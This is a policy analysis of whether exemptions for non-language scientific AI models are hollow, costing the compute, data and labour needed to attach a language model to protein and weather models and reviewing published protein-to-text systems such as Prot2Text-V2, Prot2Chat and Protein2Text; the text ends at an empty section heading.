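# The cost of adding a natural-language interface to a scientific AI model, and what it means for exemptions based on output type

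## Background: scientific models, language interfaces and exemptions by output type

Scientific AI models are neural networks that are trained on, and produce, data other than human language, such as protein sequences, medical scans or atmospheric records. Some rules and proposals are less strict with these models than with chatbots, on the view that a model that cannot produce human language is narrower and less dangerous. An output-modality exemption is a provision that spares a model some restriction because of the type of output it produces (a "modality" is a type of data).

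A model's output type can change after training. A developer can join a finished scientific model to an existing large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, to make a system that takes questions and gives answers in ordinary words. This conversion is a retrofit, and the result is a joined system. If retrofits are cheap and effective, an exemption by output type may exclude very little.

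### What scientific models take in and put out

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, with a different letter for each of the twenty standard kinds. A structure-prediction model takes that string and outputs the three-dimensional coordinates of the atoms in the folded chain. A protein language model such as ESM2 takes the same string and outputs a list of numbers for each position in the chain. It is called a "language" model by analogy, since its training text consists of amino-acid strings and contains no English.

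An imaging model takes in a grid of brightness values, or a stack of grids for a CT or MRI scan. Depending on its training, it outputs a probability for each finding on a fixed list, an outline around an organ or tumour, or a list of numbers that summarises the image.

Weather models take in maps and produce maps. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, takes in two states of the global atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) lists the contents of a state in the small version of the model as six variables, such as temperature and wind, at each of 13 pressure levels, plus four surface variables and rainfall. On a one-degree grid, each of these 83 output maps has about 65,000 points, so a single forecast step produces roughly 5.4 million numbers. For a longer forecast, the user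 feeds the output back in and runs the model again.

None of these models can follow a written request. GraphCast, for example, takes only maps of physical quantities as input, so a user can't ask it whether it will rain in Lagos on Thursday. Adding a text box would not help, because nothing in the training data connected words with pressure fields. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report I*, make the same point about models of biological molecules. Each maps a fixed kind of input to a fixed kind of output, and none takes an instruction in natural language or explains its answer. Some scientific models do adapt to new jobs. *MAUSAM* (2025) notes that Microsoft's weather model Aurora also has versions for air quality, ocean waves and hurricanes. But each of those required further training on new data, not just a different request.

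The internal layout of these models makes a retrofit possible. *Xaurora* (2026) describes three parts in Aurora: an encoder that turns the atmospheric state into an internal grid of numbers, a backbone that does most of the processing on that grid, and a decoder that turns the result back into physical quantities. GraphCast has the same broad arrangement, according to *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026). The internal numbers are embeddings, lists that each represent a piece of the input in a form other networks can use. Anyone with a copy of the model can read them out before they reach the decoder.

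### How a retrofit works

Language models also use embeddings. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), look up an embedding for each, pass the sequence through many layers, and predict the next token. The later layers don't require an embedding to come from a word, so if a developer places a suitable list of numbers in the sequence, the layers will process it along with the rest.

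When a user asks "What does this protein do?", the scientific model's encoder turns the protein into embeddings, perhaps one for each amino acid. These differ in length from the language model's word embeddings and encode information differently, so a small trained module, the adapter, converts them. The simplest adapter is a projection layer, which in its most basic form multiplies each embedding *e* by a matrix *W* and adds a constant *b*: *h* = *We* + *b*. *h* has the same length as a word embedding. The language model then processes the converted embeddings with the words of the question and produces its answer one token at a time.

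The matrix is useless until the developer trains it, which takes many pairs of scientific input and correct text, such as proteins with written descriptions of their functions. The training program compares the model's answer with the correct text, works backwards through the network to find how much each weight (an adjustable number in the network, also called a parameter) contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly. After enough pairs, the adapter maps proteins of a given kind to points near those in the language model's input space that lead to the right words.

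Calpha, the system Liu and colleagues built, departs a little from this recipe. It joins ESM2 to Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model with about nine billion weights. Liu and colleagues first gave Qwen a new token for each amino acid, so that a protein can be included in an ordinary chat message. Their adapter then adds the ESM2 information to each amino-acid token. They set the adapter's output to zero at the start of training so that the new signal comes in gradually and does not disrupt the language model from the first step.

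A retrofit can also work in reverse, turning a written request into a scientific output, and Calpha does both. When a user asks for a protein's structure, Qwen can produce a special token that switches on a second specialist model, SimpleFold, which generates atomic coordinates. A small connecting module reads the internal numbers from nine of Qwen's layers at the amino-acid positions and converts them into input for SimpleFold. This input is SimpleFold's only source of information about the protein.

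A request can trigger a scientific output without steering it. Liu and colleagues tested five ways of asking for a structure, and four of them triggered folding on every sequence they evaluated. They say it remains an open question whether the wording of a request, such as "show the form it takes when bound to the drug", can change the resulting structure. If it could, a user with no training in the field could direct a specialist model, and a regulator would have more reason to care about the system than if requests only triggered the output.

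Another option, tool calling, involves no joint training. In tool calling, a language model runs the scientific model as a separate program and reads its output. The language model's reasoning can then affect the result only through the scientific model's ordinary inputs.

### Frozen weights, LoRA and full fine-tuning

Retrofits differ most in how much of the two existing models the developer changes. When the developer freezes a model, the error signal passes backwards through it to reach the adapter, but training changes only the adapter's weights.

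Full fine-tuning is further training that updates every weight in a model. *Finetuning a Weather Foundation Model with Lightweight Decoders for Unseen Physical Processes* (2025) compares full fine-tuning with small add-on decoders as ways to make Aurora handle new physical variables. For full fine-tuning, the researchers added a small input and output layer for each new variable and then trained all 1.3 billion weights.

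LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a middle option between these. It freezes a large weight matrix *W* and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, *BA*. Training changes only *B* and *A*. A square matrix 4,096 numbers wide, the width of Qwen in Calpha, holds about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16 (the narrow dimension of *A* and *B*), the two thin matrices together hold 131,072, less than 1% as many.

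Published descriptions can make a retrofit look as if it took less training than it did. Calpha's final training stage adjusted only 8.4 million weights and froze the rest. But Liu and colleagues make clear that this figure covers only the final stage, and that they had already trained all of Qwen's roughly nine billion weights in the stage before.

The number of trained weights is also a poor measure of the computing involved, because data must still pass through the frozen parts. The usual measure is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. Operations on numbers stored with more bits take more work, so a legal text has to specify a number format. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the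 Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses either the equivalent in 16-bit operations or the total in the developer's own format, whichever is higher.

### Why exempt models by output type?

Limits on AI training mostly work by counting FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight treaty proposals, four of which give numerical thresholds, with outright bans starting between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. Few people think FLOP is the right quantity to limit. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer limits based on what a system can do, but that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it.

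A FLOP count doesn't depend on what the training is for, which becomes a problem as limits get lower. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compares the computing needed for several ordinary uses of AI, including protein structure prediction, with that needed for a set of harmful campaigns. Every ordinary use needed more than any of the campaigns. Lowering a limit enough to stop the campaigns would therefore restrict work such as protein structure prediction first. A regulator that wants a strict limit without restricting useful science needs a second way to sort models.

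One way to grant exemptions is case by case. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's technical body exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities it judges safe. This protects useful work, but experts must examine applications, and their decisions could be slow or political.

Anyone can see whether a model produces sentences or pressure maps without making such a judgement or running tests, and before training has begun. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) already use a criterion that includes output type. Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission explicitly aimed for a criterion that is easy to check, because many developers have to work out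 for themselves whether the law covers them.

The European Commission also argues that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output brings such a wide range of abilities. This seems right about models as they leave training, but it is less clear that the argument applies to a model that someone can connect to a language model afterwards.

### Three tests of a hollow exemption

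An exemption is hollow if a developer can meet it on paper and still obtain, at little extra cost, the thing it exists to exclude. Whether that is true of an output-modality exemption depends on three questions:

1. Is conversion cheap?
2. Does the joined system gain something that the restriction exists to withhold, beyond what the borrowed language model already had?
3. Can conversion take place without a rule applying to it or anyone noticing?

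The exemption is hollow only if the answer to all three is yes.

Adding a language interface may cost little compared with training a large scientific model but still be too expensive for a university group. Computing may be the smaller part of the cost if experts have to write the descriptions that go with the data. The low cost of an adapter should also worry nobody if its accounts of a protein are fluent but false.

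The question about gain is the easiest to skip. Suppose a developer uses the exemption to train a very large protein model and then attaches a free language model of modest ability. The joined system can now discuss history and write computer code, but the language model could already do both on its own. A training limit would not have made that language model unavailable. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can feasibly stop people from using models whose weights are already public, and the treaty regime in *The Closing Window* (2026) would expressly permit people to run existing systems. If the restriction aims to prevent more capable general AI, the exemption has failed only if the protein training made the system better at reasoning or planning in general. If it aims to keep dangerous biology away from people without expertise, the exemption has failed even if all the joined system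 does is let them use a specialist model they could not have operated before.

Calpha needs to be compared with both the language model and the protein models it combines. Liu and colleagues asked four leading chat models to write out protein structures without tools, and the results scored little better than a random walk. Calpha can fold proteins, so it has clearly gained something over a language model alone. But adding the language model did not improve the folding, since a baseline in which ESM2 feeds SimpleFold directly had a higher average score on all three test sets. The protein training also weakened general knowledge, lowering Qwen's accuracy on a set of 350 exam questions from 77.4% to 70.3%. On this evidence, the combined system has slightly weaker versions of the abilities of the models it combines. Having them in one place may still matter for access to biology, but it is not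 evidence of a more capable general AI.

Legal limits on training compute are already known to miss some gains in ability. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that make a model more capable while keeping its training compute under a legal threshold. One is fine-tuning, which took less than a tenth of the original training compute in the three families of fine-tuned models the paper plots. Joining two different models is not among the four, but it raises the same problem, because changing what a system can do this way may take far less compute than the training the law measures. If the models are joined through tool calling, there is no training run to measure. A rule could still cover a retrofit that training limits miss if it applied when someone releases or sells the joined system.

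There are five kinds of evidence on these questions. Calculations give a range of costs without building anything, but they depend on assumptions about how much data a retrofit needs. Reports of built systems replace some of those assumptions with actual hardware and hours, though they tend to omit salaries and failed attempts. Controlled experiments vary one component at a time, so they can show which parts need training and how much scientific information gets through the adapter. Tool-calling agents show how far a developer can get without any training. The texts of the rules determine whether a cheap, useful conversion is also lawful.

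## Calculating the compute, data and labour

Before building anything, a developer can estimate the compute for a retrofit from the size of the two models, the number of tokens in the training data and which weights will be trained. Paired data and labour are harder to price, and in a small retrofit they cost much more than the compute.

### Operations per token

Almost all the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying lists of numbers by matrices of weights. When a layer turns an input *x* into an output *y* = *Wx*, each weight in *W* is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. Running a token through a model of *P* weights (the forward pass) therefore takes about 2*P* FLOP.

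Training adds a backward pass, which does two calculations at each layer:

- how the error would change if the layer's *input* changed, which the layer before it needs in order to continue the calculation (2*P* over the whole model)
- how the error would change if each *weight* changed, which the training program needs in order to adjust the weights (another 2*P*)

Full fine-tuning needs the forward pass and both of these calculations, so it takes about 6*P* FLOP per token. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines gives the same rule, *C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*, where *C* is total compute and *D* is the number of training tokens.

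If the developer freezes the language model, the second calculation is unnecessary because the model's weights don't change. The first is still needed because the error signal must pass back through every layer to reach the adapter. Training compute is therefore about 4*P* per token, so freezing the language model saves only a third of the compute, however small the adapter is.

LoRA also takes about 4*P*, plus a little for its added matrices. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide for users of the company's free training software, puts LoRA's compute at about 67% of that for full fine-tuning, which is the ratio of 4 to 6. The saving shrinks as the added matrices grow. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, the research the guide draws on, rank-256 matrices throughout an 8-billion-weight model add 0.7 billion weights. At 6 FLOP for each of those, LoRA would take about 75% as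 much compute as full fine-tuning.

LoRA saves more in memory. Full fine-tuning has to store a gradient and several running averages for every weight, often at higher precision than the weights. Thinking Machines estimates that full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the same model, and that LoRA needs only slightly more than running it.

The scientific model's encoder uses the least compute per weight. It comes before the adapter, so if it is frozen, training doesn't need to send an error signal back through it. It needs only a forward pass, which takes 2 FLOP per weight for each amino acid or other unit of input. A frozen encoder's output for a given protein also never changes, so a developer can run it once per protein, store the embeddings and reuse them on every later pass through the data.

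These rules leave out attention, the step that compares each token with the ones before it. Attention takes more compute as the sequence gets longer, but for an 8-billion-weight model with 32 layers and sequences of 500 tokens, it adds less than 2%.

### A small retrofit

Prot2Text-V2 is a good template for a small budget. Fei, Chatziannastasis and colleagues (2025), in *Prot2Text-V2*, joined the 3-billion-weight version of ESM2 to the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, to make a system that describes what a protein does. Their adapter is a projection layer made of two matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. ESM2's embeddings are 2,560 numbers long and Llama's are 4,096, so the matrices contain:

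- 2,560 × 4,096 ≈ 10.5 million weights
- 4,096 × 4,096 ≈ 16.8 million weights

The total is about 27 million, or 0.3% of the number in the language model.

Suppose a developer freezes both models and trains only the adapter, on one million pairs of proteins and text. Each pair takes up 500 positions in the language model's input: 350 for the amino acids and 150 for a question and its answer. One pass through the data then costs:

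- language model: 4 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁸) = 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP
- encoder: 2 × (3 × 10⁹) × (3.5 × 10⁸) = 2.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

Together that is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The adapter's own arithmetic adds less than half a percent.

The H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. Real training runs fall well short of this, partly because moving data in and out of memory takes time. At 40% of peak, one H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour and would finish this run in about 13 hours. At the 50% the Commission assumes in its examples, it would take about ten hours. The two models also fit on one chip, since their 11 billion weights take up about 22 gigabytes at two bytes each and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory.

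Changing the training recipe affects the training time less than one might expect. Full fine-tuning of the language model would train about 300 times as many weights but raise the time only from 13 hours to 18. It would, however, need more than one chip. Three passes through the data instead of one would take about 35 hours.

Fei and colleagues first trained the adapter and part of the encoder to bring each protein's embedding close to the language model's internal representation of the matching description. In this stage, the text needs only a forward pass through the first half of the language model. By the same accounting, a million pairs would take four or five H100-hours. The team then trained the language model with LoRA, which takes about 4*P* per token.

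Storing the embeddings is hardly worthwhile at this scale. Each protein produces 350 lists of 2,560 numbers, so a million proteins need about 1.8 terabytes of disk space, while recomputing the embeddings with the encoder takes an hour and a half.

The estimate is much more sensitive to how many positions each example takes up. If a developer gave each of the 65,000 points on a one-degree weather map its own position, processing one map would take 130 times as much compute as one of the protein examples, and attention at that length would at least double that figure. A retrofit of a weather model therefore has to compress the map into far fewer positions before passing it to the language model, which risks losing detail.

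### A large retrofit

A better-funded developer might choose a language model with 70 billion weights, train it on 10 billion tokens and update every weight. That takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹⁰ = 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or roughly 3,000 H100-hours. The 3-billion-weight encoder adds about 1%.

Full fine-tuning makes more sense here than in the small case. Thinking Machines found that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but falls behind when the dataset holds more information than the added matrices can store. Ten billion tokens could well exceed that capacity, at least at low ranks.

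This run needs a cluster. Each weight takes up about 16 bytes during training, including its gradient, running averages and a high-precision copy, so 70 billion weights need 1.1 terabytes. That fills the memory of 14 H100s before any data is loaded. A cluster of 64 H100s would finish the run in about two days.

### Rental prices

Few developers need to buy chips for jobs of this size, because cloud companies rent them by the hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two prices for mid-October. An index of completed rentals was at $2.74 per H100-hour, and the median advertised price across 36 listings was $3.53. At these prices, the small retrofit costs about $35 to $45 and the large one about $8,100 to $10,400.

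Large cloud companies charge more. Amazon's prepaid blocks cost $5.97 per H100-hour, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026). *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), published on a chip-rental firm's website, lists the most expensive on-demand machines at about $12.29. Even at that price, the small retrofit would cost only $156 and the large one about $36,000.

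Finding chips to rent may be harder than paying for them. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that in early 2026 on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of chip, and that the price of one-year H100 contracts had risen from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Such a shortage would delay someone who needs 64 chips at once much more than someone who needs one chip overnight.

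### Compared with training the scientific model

EvolutionaryScale's protein model ESM3 is a useful comparison because its largest version is the kind of model that an exemption based on output type would affect. ESM3 takes in and produces tokens that represent the sequence, structure and function of proteins, and it doesn't write sentences.

The published figures for ESM3's training compute conflict. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) attributes 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion weights and is free to download. But the developers' own paper, *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024), gives that figure for the largest version, which has 98.5 billion weights and was trained on about 1.8 trillion tokens. It lists two runs for the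 1.4-billion version, of 6.7 × 10²⁰ and 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. Biohub's announcement of the model, *ESM3*, also gives "over 10²⁴" FLOP for the version with 98 billion weights.

By the 6*PD* rule, training a model with 98.5 billion weights on 1.8 trillion tokens takes 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A model with 1.4 billion weights would have to train on about 127 trillion tokens to use that much compute, but Hayes and colleagues had 771 billion unique ones. The figure that Qureshi and colleagues give for the small model is therefore about 400 times too high, and the model falls well below the Commission's 10²³ FLOP line.

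The table compares the retrofits with ESM3 and with two language models. All the hours are calculated for H100s running at 40% of peak speed, so they are not the hours that the original developers used.

| Training run | FLOP | H100-hours | Cost at $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small retrofit | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 13 | $35 |
| Small retrofit with a 98.5-billion-weight encoder | 8.5 × 10¹⁹ | 60 | $160 |
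| Large retrofit | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 2,950 | $8,100 |
| ESM3, 1.4 billion weights (longer run) | 2.7 × 10²¹ | 1,900 | $5,200 |
| ESM3, 7.7 billion weights | 2.5 × 10²² | 17,300 | $48,000 |
| ESM3, 98.5 billion weights | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | 751,000 | $2.1 million |
| Language model, 3.8 billion weights, 3.3 trillion tokens | 7.5 × 10²² | 53,000 | $144,000 |
| Language model, 8 billion weights, 12 trillion tokens | 5.8 × 10²³ | 404,000 | $1.1 million |

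A retrofit takes far less compute than training the largest ESM3. The second row is the fairest comparison, because its encoder is a model of that size. Encoding a million proteins with 98.5 billion weights takes four times as much compute as running and training through the language model, but the total is still less than 0.01% of the compute used to train ESM3. The large retrofit takes 0.4%.

For a small scientific model, the large retrofit can take more compute than the original training. It would take about one and a half times as much for the 1.4-billion-parameter version of ESM3. A developer with a model that small would probably choose the small retrofit, which would take under 1% of the original training compute. Relative to the original training, adding an interface takes the least compute for the very large training runs that a compute limit exists to catch.

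EvolutionaryScale offers the larger versions only through an online service, so outsiders can't access the weights and can get embeddings only if the service provides them. For a model like that, the developer who claimed the exemption is best placed to carry out a retrofit.

### The price of the borrowed language model

Both budgets leave out the cost of the language model because someone else paid to train it. The retrofit would be far more expensive if the developer had to train one.

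The European Commission calculates the training compute of seven unnamed small language models, which have between 600 million and 3.8 billion weights. The totals range from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest total belongs to a model with only a billion weights, which took 370,000 H100-hours to train, or about $1 million at $2.74 an hour. Even the smallest total is about 4,000 times the compute used for the small retrofit and 18 times that used for the large one.

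Those models are also smaller than the ones in the retrofits. One of the Commission's examples trained on 12 trillion tokens. Training the 8-billion-weight model on that many tokens would take 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 32,000 times as much as the small retrofit. Training the 70-billion-weight model on 12 trillion tokens would take 1,200 times as much compute as the large retrofit, which updates the same 70 billion weights but uses only 10 billion tokens.

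This gap in tokens explains the low price. The language model has already learned grammar, general knowledge and question answering from trillions of tokens of text. The adapter only has to learn to match proteins to concepts the language model can already represent, and a few hundred million tokens may be enough for that. A developer with the same million pairs but no language model could not train a system that holds a conversation.

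Language models that are already public would remain available under a strict limit on new training. The limit would hold the language half of every joined system at roughly the quality of the best open model available when the limit took effect, while the scientific half could keep growing under the exemption.

### Paired data

Much of the text needed to train an adapter for proteins already exists. Fei and colleagues trained theirs on about 250,000 entries from SwissProt, a public database in which expert curators describe what each protein does. Other developers can use these descriptions for free.

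A quarter of a million descriptions is short of the million pairs in the small budget, and descriptions alone don't teach a system to answer questions. A common remedy is to have a language model turn database entries into questions and answers. Suppose each request contains 1,000 tokens of instructions and database text, and the model writes 150 tokens in reply. ModelIndex.ai's *CloudGPU API Pricing* (2026) lists one provider's November prices. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b costs $0.135 per million tokens read and $0.54 per million written, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash costs twice as much. A million pairs would cost:

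- $216 with gpt-oss-120b
- $432 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash
- $756 or $1,512 if the model also writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer

Writing the training text costs 6 to 43 times as much as the $35 training run. For the large retrofit, which would need 20 million pairs of the same length, the text would cost $4,300 to $30,000.

Writing the pairs also takes compute, which a FLOP count of the training run would leave out. If an 8-billion-weight model wrote them, it would use 2*P* FLOP for each of the 1,150 tokens it read or wrote per pair. That adds another 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, as much as the training. The Commission includes the compute used to generate synthetic data in a model's cumulative compute, even for samples the developer throws away, unless the data is public.

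Generated questions can't add knowledge that the database lacks. If a language model rephrases a curator's note in ten ways, all ten will repeat any mistake in it. A protein that nobody has studied has no note to rephrase, so any note a language model writes about it is a guess. The million generated pairs are therefore less useful than a million independent descriptions, though it is hard to say by how much.

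Some kinds of data have no equivalent of SwissProt, so experts would have to write the text. If a description takes ten minutes and an expert's time costs $50 an hour, a million descriptions would take 167,000 hours and cost $8.3 million. Only this expense could plausibly make retrofitting a large model cost as much as the model itself, so developers look for text already written for another purpose, such as the reports that radiologists file with scans. Where such text exists and the developer can lawfully obtain it, data is a minor cost.

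### Labour

A developer doesn't have to start from a blank page. Fei and colleagues published their source code, and Hugging Face distributes free software for LoRA and other kinds of fine-tuning, with instructions for using it. The projection layer itself is a few lines of code. What remains is mostly fitting things together:

- swapping in a different encoder and changing the widths of the matrices
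- converting the database into the format that the training program expects
- getting the run to work on the rented machine
- checking that the answers depend on the scientific input

The small retrofit would take one engineer with experience of training models perhaps two to six weeks. At $100 an hour, that is $8,000 to $24,000, which is hundreds of times the cost of the chips. The large retrofit would probably take three to six months, or roughly $50,000 to $100,000, because it involves keeping a job running across dozens of chips and managing much more data.

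Coding agents are lowering these figures quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluator METR reported the length of task that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person needs. This length was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and the length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

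Most of the steps in a small retrofit are shorter than 27 hours, and many have an obvious test of success, such as whether the program runs or the error on unseen examples falls. An agent that fails half the time can try again at little cost, because the training run costs $35. An engineer who leaves the coding to an agent might spend two to five days setting the task and checking the results. That reduces the labour cost to between $1,600 and $4,000, plus the charge for using the agent.

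Agents help less with judging whether the finished system is right about proteins. A retrofit can run without errors and produce fluent text even when the language model isn't using the embeddings and is just writing a typical description. An agent could test for this if asked, but a person without the relevant background may not know to ask.

Chips, generated text and labour together cost between $2,000 and $26,000 for the small retrofit, and between $60,000 and $150,000 for the large one. A single graduate student could afford the lower end of the small range. The upper end of the large range is the size of a modest research grant, and about 7% of the $2.1 million that the compute for the largest ESM3 would cost at the same rental price.

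### Costs outside the budgets

These budgets allow for only one training run, and the first run seldom works. Developers try different learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights), adapter designs and mixtures of data, and they discard most of the results. A hundred full-length trial runs would raise the compute cost of the small retrofit from $35 to $3,500. For the large retrofit, they would cost $800,000, so a sensible developer would do most of the experimenting on a smaller model or a fraction of the data.

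Developers can skip many trials by starting from published results. Thinking Machines tested LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with a range of learning rates, and found that the best learning rate for LoRA is consistently about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. It also found that LoRA works better when applied to all of a model's layers than to the attention layers alone, as many earlier projects had done.

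Official compute totals are a poor guide to this spending. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers need not count exploratory experiments to find better techniques, or runs that only evaluate a model. They also need not count recomputation, a common way to save memory by repeating parts of the forward pass instead of storing the results. Recomputing the whole forward pass would add another 2*P* per token and lengthen the small retrofit from 13 hours to 18 without changing the official total.

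Data cleaning takes more labour than compute. Databases contain duplicates, missing fields and near-identical proteins from related species. If one of two closely related proteins is in the training data and the other is in the test set, a system can score well by repeating the description it has already learned. Fei and colleagues therefore tested their system on proteins with little similarity to those in the training set. Splitting the data this way is routine for a specialist, but a newcomer could easily skip it and get an inflated score.

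Evaluation can cost more than the rest of a small retrofit. Automatic scores, such as the number of words an answer shares with the database entry, are almost free, but an answer can share most of its words with the correct one and still give the wrong protein function. An expert who spends five minutes on each of 1,000 answers will work about 83 hours, which costs about $8,300 at $100 an hour. If nobody has studied the protein, only a laboratory experiment can show whether the answer is true.

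## Published systems: protein and genome models that answer in text

Research groups have already built systems that answer questions about proteins in English, so the estimates above can be checked against real projects. Three of them, Prot2Text-V2, Prot2Chat and Protein2Text, came out in 2025 with details of their hardware and training times. Each joins a protein encoder to a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Renting the chips for the final training run would cost somewhere between $110 and $4,400. Evolla, the most expensive system, took hundreds or thousands of times as much compute, mainly because it used a much larger language model and 546 million generated examples.

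### From amino acids to a sentence

Prot2Text-V2 is the system from which the small budget took its design. Fei and colleagues illustrate it with the human amyloid precursor protein, which is involved in Alzheimer's disease and whose sequence begins M, L, P, G, L, A. The system turns that string into a description in four steps:

1. ESM2 takes the string and produces a list of 2,560 numbers for each amino acid. The program cuts off anything after the first 1,024 amino acids, though most proteins are shorter than that.
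2. The projection layer converts each list *e* into a list *h* of 4,096 numbers: *h* = LN(*W*₂ σ(*W*₁*e*)). *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the two trained matrices, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and LN rescales the result to a standard range.
3. The program writes a prompt that asks for a description of the protein's function and contains one placeholder token per amino acid. Llama looks up a word embedding for every token in the prompt, and the program then overwrites the placeholders' embeddings with the converted lists.
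4. Llama produces the answer, which starts with "Functions as a cell surface".

Llama never receives the letters M, L, P, G. All its information about the protein comes through the projection layer, unless the user types in the protein's name or species. Fei and colleagues left out each of those details 80% of the time during training so that the system would not depend on them.

Training had two stages. In the first, Fei and colleagues froze Llama and trained the projection layer, along with LoRA matrices in ESM2, to match proteins with their descriptions. The program averages a protein's converted embeddings into a single list *p*. It also runs the description through the first 16 of Llama's 32 layers and averages the result into a list *t*. The training then minimises

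−log [ exp(*p*·*t*/τ) / Σᵢ exp(*p*·*t*ᵢ/τ) ]

where *p*·*t* measures how similar the two lists are, the sum runs over a batch of 1,024 descriptions, and τ is a constant set to 0.07. The result is small only if the protein is much more similar to its own description than to the others in the batch. A second term does the same with the standard deviations of the embeddings, and it counts for 30% of the total.

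In the second stage, Fei and colleagues trained rank-32 LoRA matrices in Llama so that it could write the descriptions. This took about 48 hours on eight A100s, the Nvidia data-centre chips that preceded the H100. The first stage took about ten hours on the same machine, for a total of about 464 A100-hours. Even at the H100 price of $2.74 an hour, that would cost about $1,300.

Training made 12 passes over the system's 248,312 proteins in the first stage and 24 in the second. If each example is 500 positions long, as in the small budget, the two stages take about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is seven times the estimate for the small retrofit, which assumed one pass over a million pairs.

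Fei and colleagues tested the system on 4,203 proteins, none of which shared more than 40% of its sequence with a training protein. They scored the answers with BLEU-4, which measures how many runs of up to four words an answer shares with the database entry, on a scale of 0 to 100. Prot2Text-V2 scored 43.3. Its predecessor, Prot2Text, scored 32.5 with GPT-2, a much older and smaller language model. P2T-GPT, which has only 160 million weights and was trained from scratch, scored 26.1. The systems differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the language model alone, but the ranking fits the earlier point that a cheap retrofit gets most of its value from training that someone else paid for.

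Prot2Text-V2 reproduced the database entry word for word in 39% of cases. This is only possible because curators often use the same sentence for many members of a protein family. For these proteins, the system has in effect learned to pick the right sentence from a list, which is useful but a narrower skill than its fluent output suggests.

### Two other designs

In *Prot2Chat*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) started from ProteinMPNN, a model that designs amino-acid sequences to fit a given three-dimensional shape. They changed its inputs, without retraining it, to include a protein's sequence as well as the positions of its atoms. They then ran nine released versions of the model and joined their outputs into a list of 1,152 numbers per amino acid.

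The adapter is more elaborate than a projection layer. It uses a method called cross-attention, with 256 trained lists of numbers called queries. For each query, the adapter calculates how similar it is to every amino acid's embedding, turns the similarities into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the embeddings. Every protein therefore takes up exactly 256 positions in the language model's input, whatever its length. The adapter has 89.7 million parameters and a small LoRA on Llama adds another 3.4 million, while ProteinMPNN stayed frozen.

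Wang and colleagues trained the system on 404,640 questions and answers, passing through the data twice. The run took about 1,600 hours on an RTX 3090, a consumer gaming card. One card would need 67 days. At the H100 rental price the run would cost $4,400, but a gaming card is far cheaper to rent, so the actual cost is probably a small fraction of that.

Prot2Chat scored 33.3 on BLEU-2, a looser version of the same score that counts runs of up to two words. Llama scored 6.4 after Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on amino-acid letters written as ordinary text. The commercial chat model Kimi scored 12.1 when the prompt included a few worked examples. Biologists with PhDs also ranked the answers of three systems, and put Prot2Chat first for 454 of 647 questions.

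In *Protein2Text*, Jararweh, Macaulay and colleagues (2025) adapted a well-known recipe for connecting images to language models. They used a smaller ESM2, with 650 million weights, and kept it frozen throughout. Their adapter uses cross-attention in a similar way to reduce each protein to 128 lists of numbers, which a two-layer projection converts for Llama. They first trained only the adapter, on 393,849 proteins with descriptions, and then trained it together with a LoRA on Llama, using 209,847 questions and answers.

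The two stages took 8 to 13 hours and 12 to 20 hours on two H100s, a total of 40 to 66 H100-hours that would cost $110 to $180. A full search for the best training settings was too expensive, so Jararweh and colleagues took many settings from earlier studies, which reduced the number of trial runs.

Protein2Text scored 28.8 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that an answer and the correct text share in the same order. The next-best protein system in the comparison scored 16.8, and Llama without an adapter scored 3.9. Protein2Text's score dropped to 23.9, still ahead of the others, on proteins that Jararweh and colleagues had held out of both training stages. The scores of Prot2Text-V2, Prot2Chat and Protein2Text aren't comparable because each team used different questions.

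### How the reported times compare with the calculations

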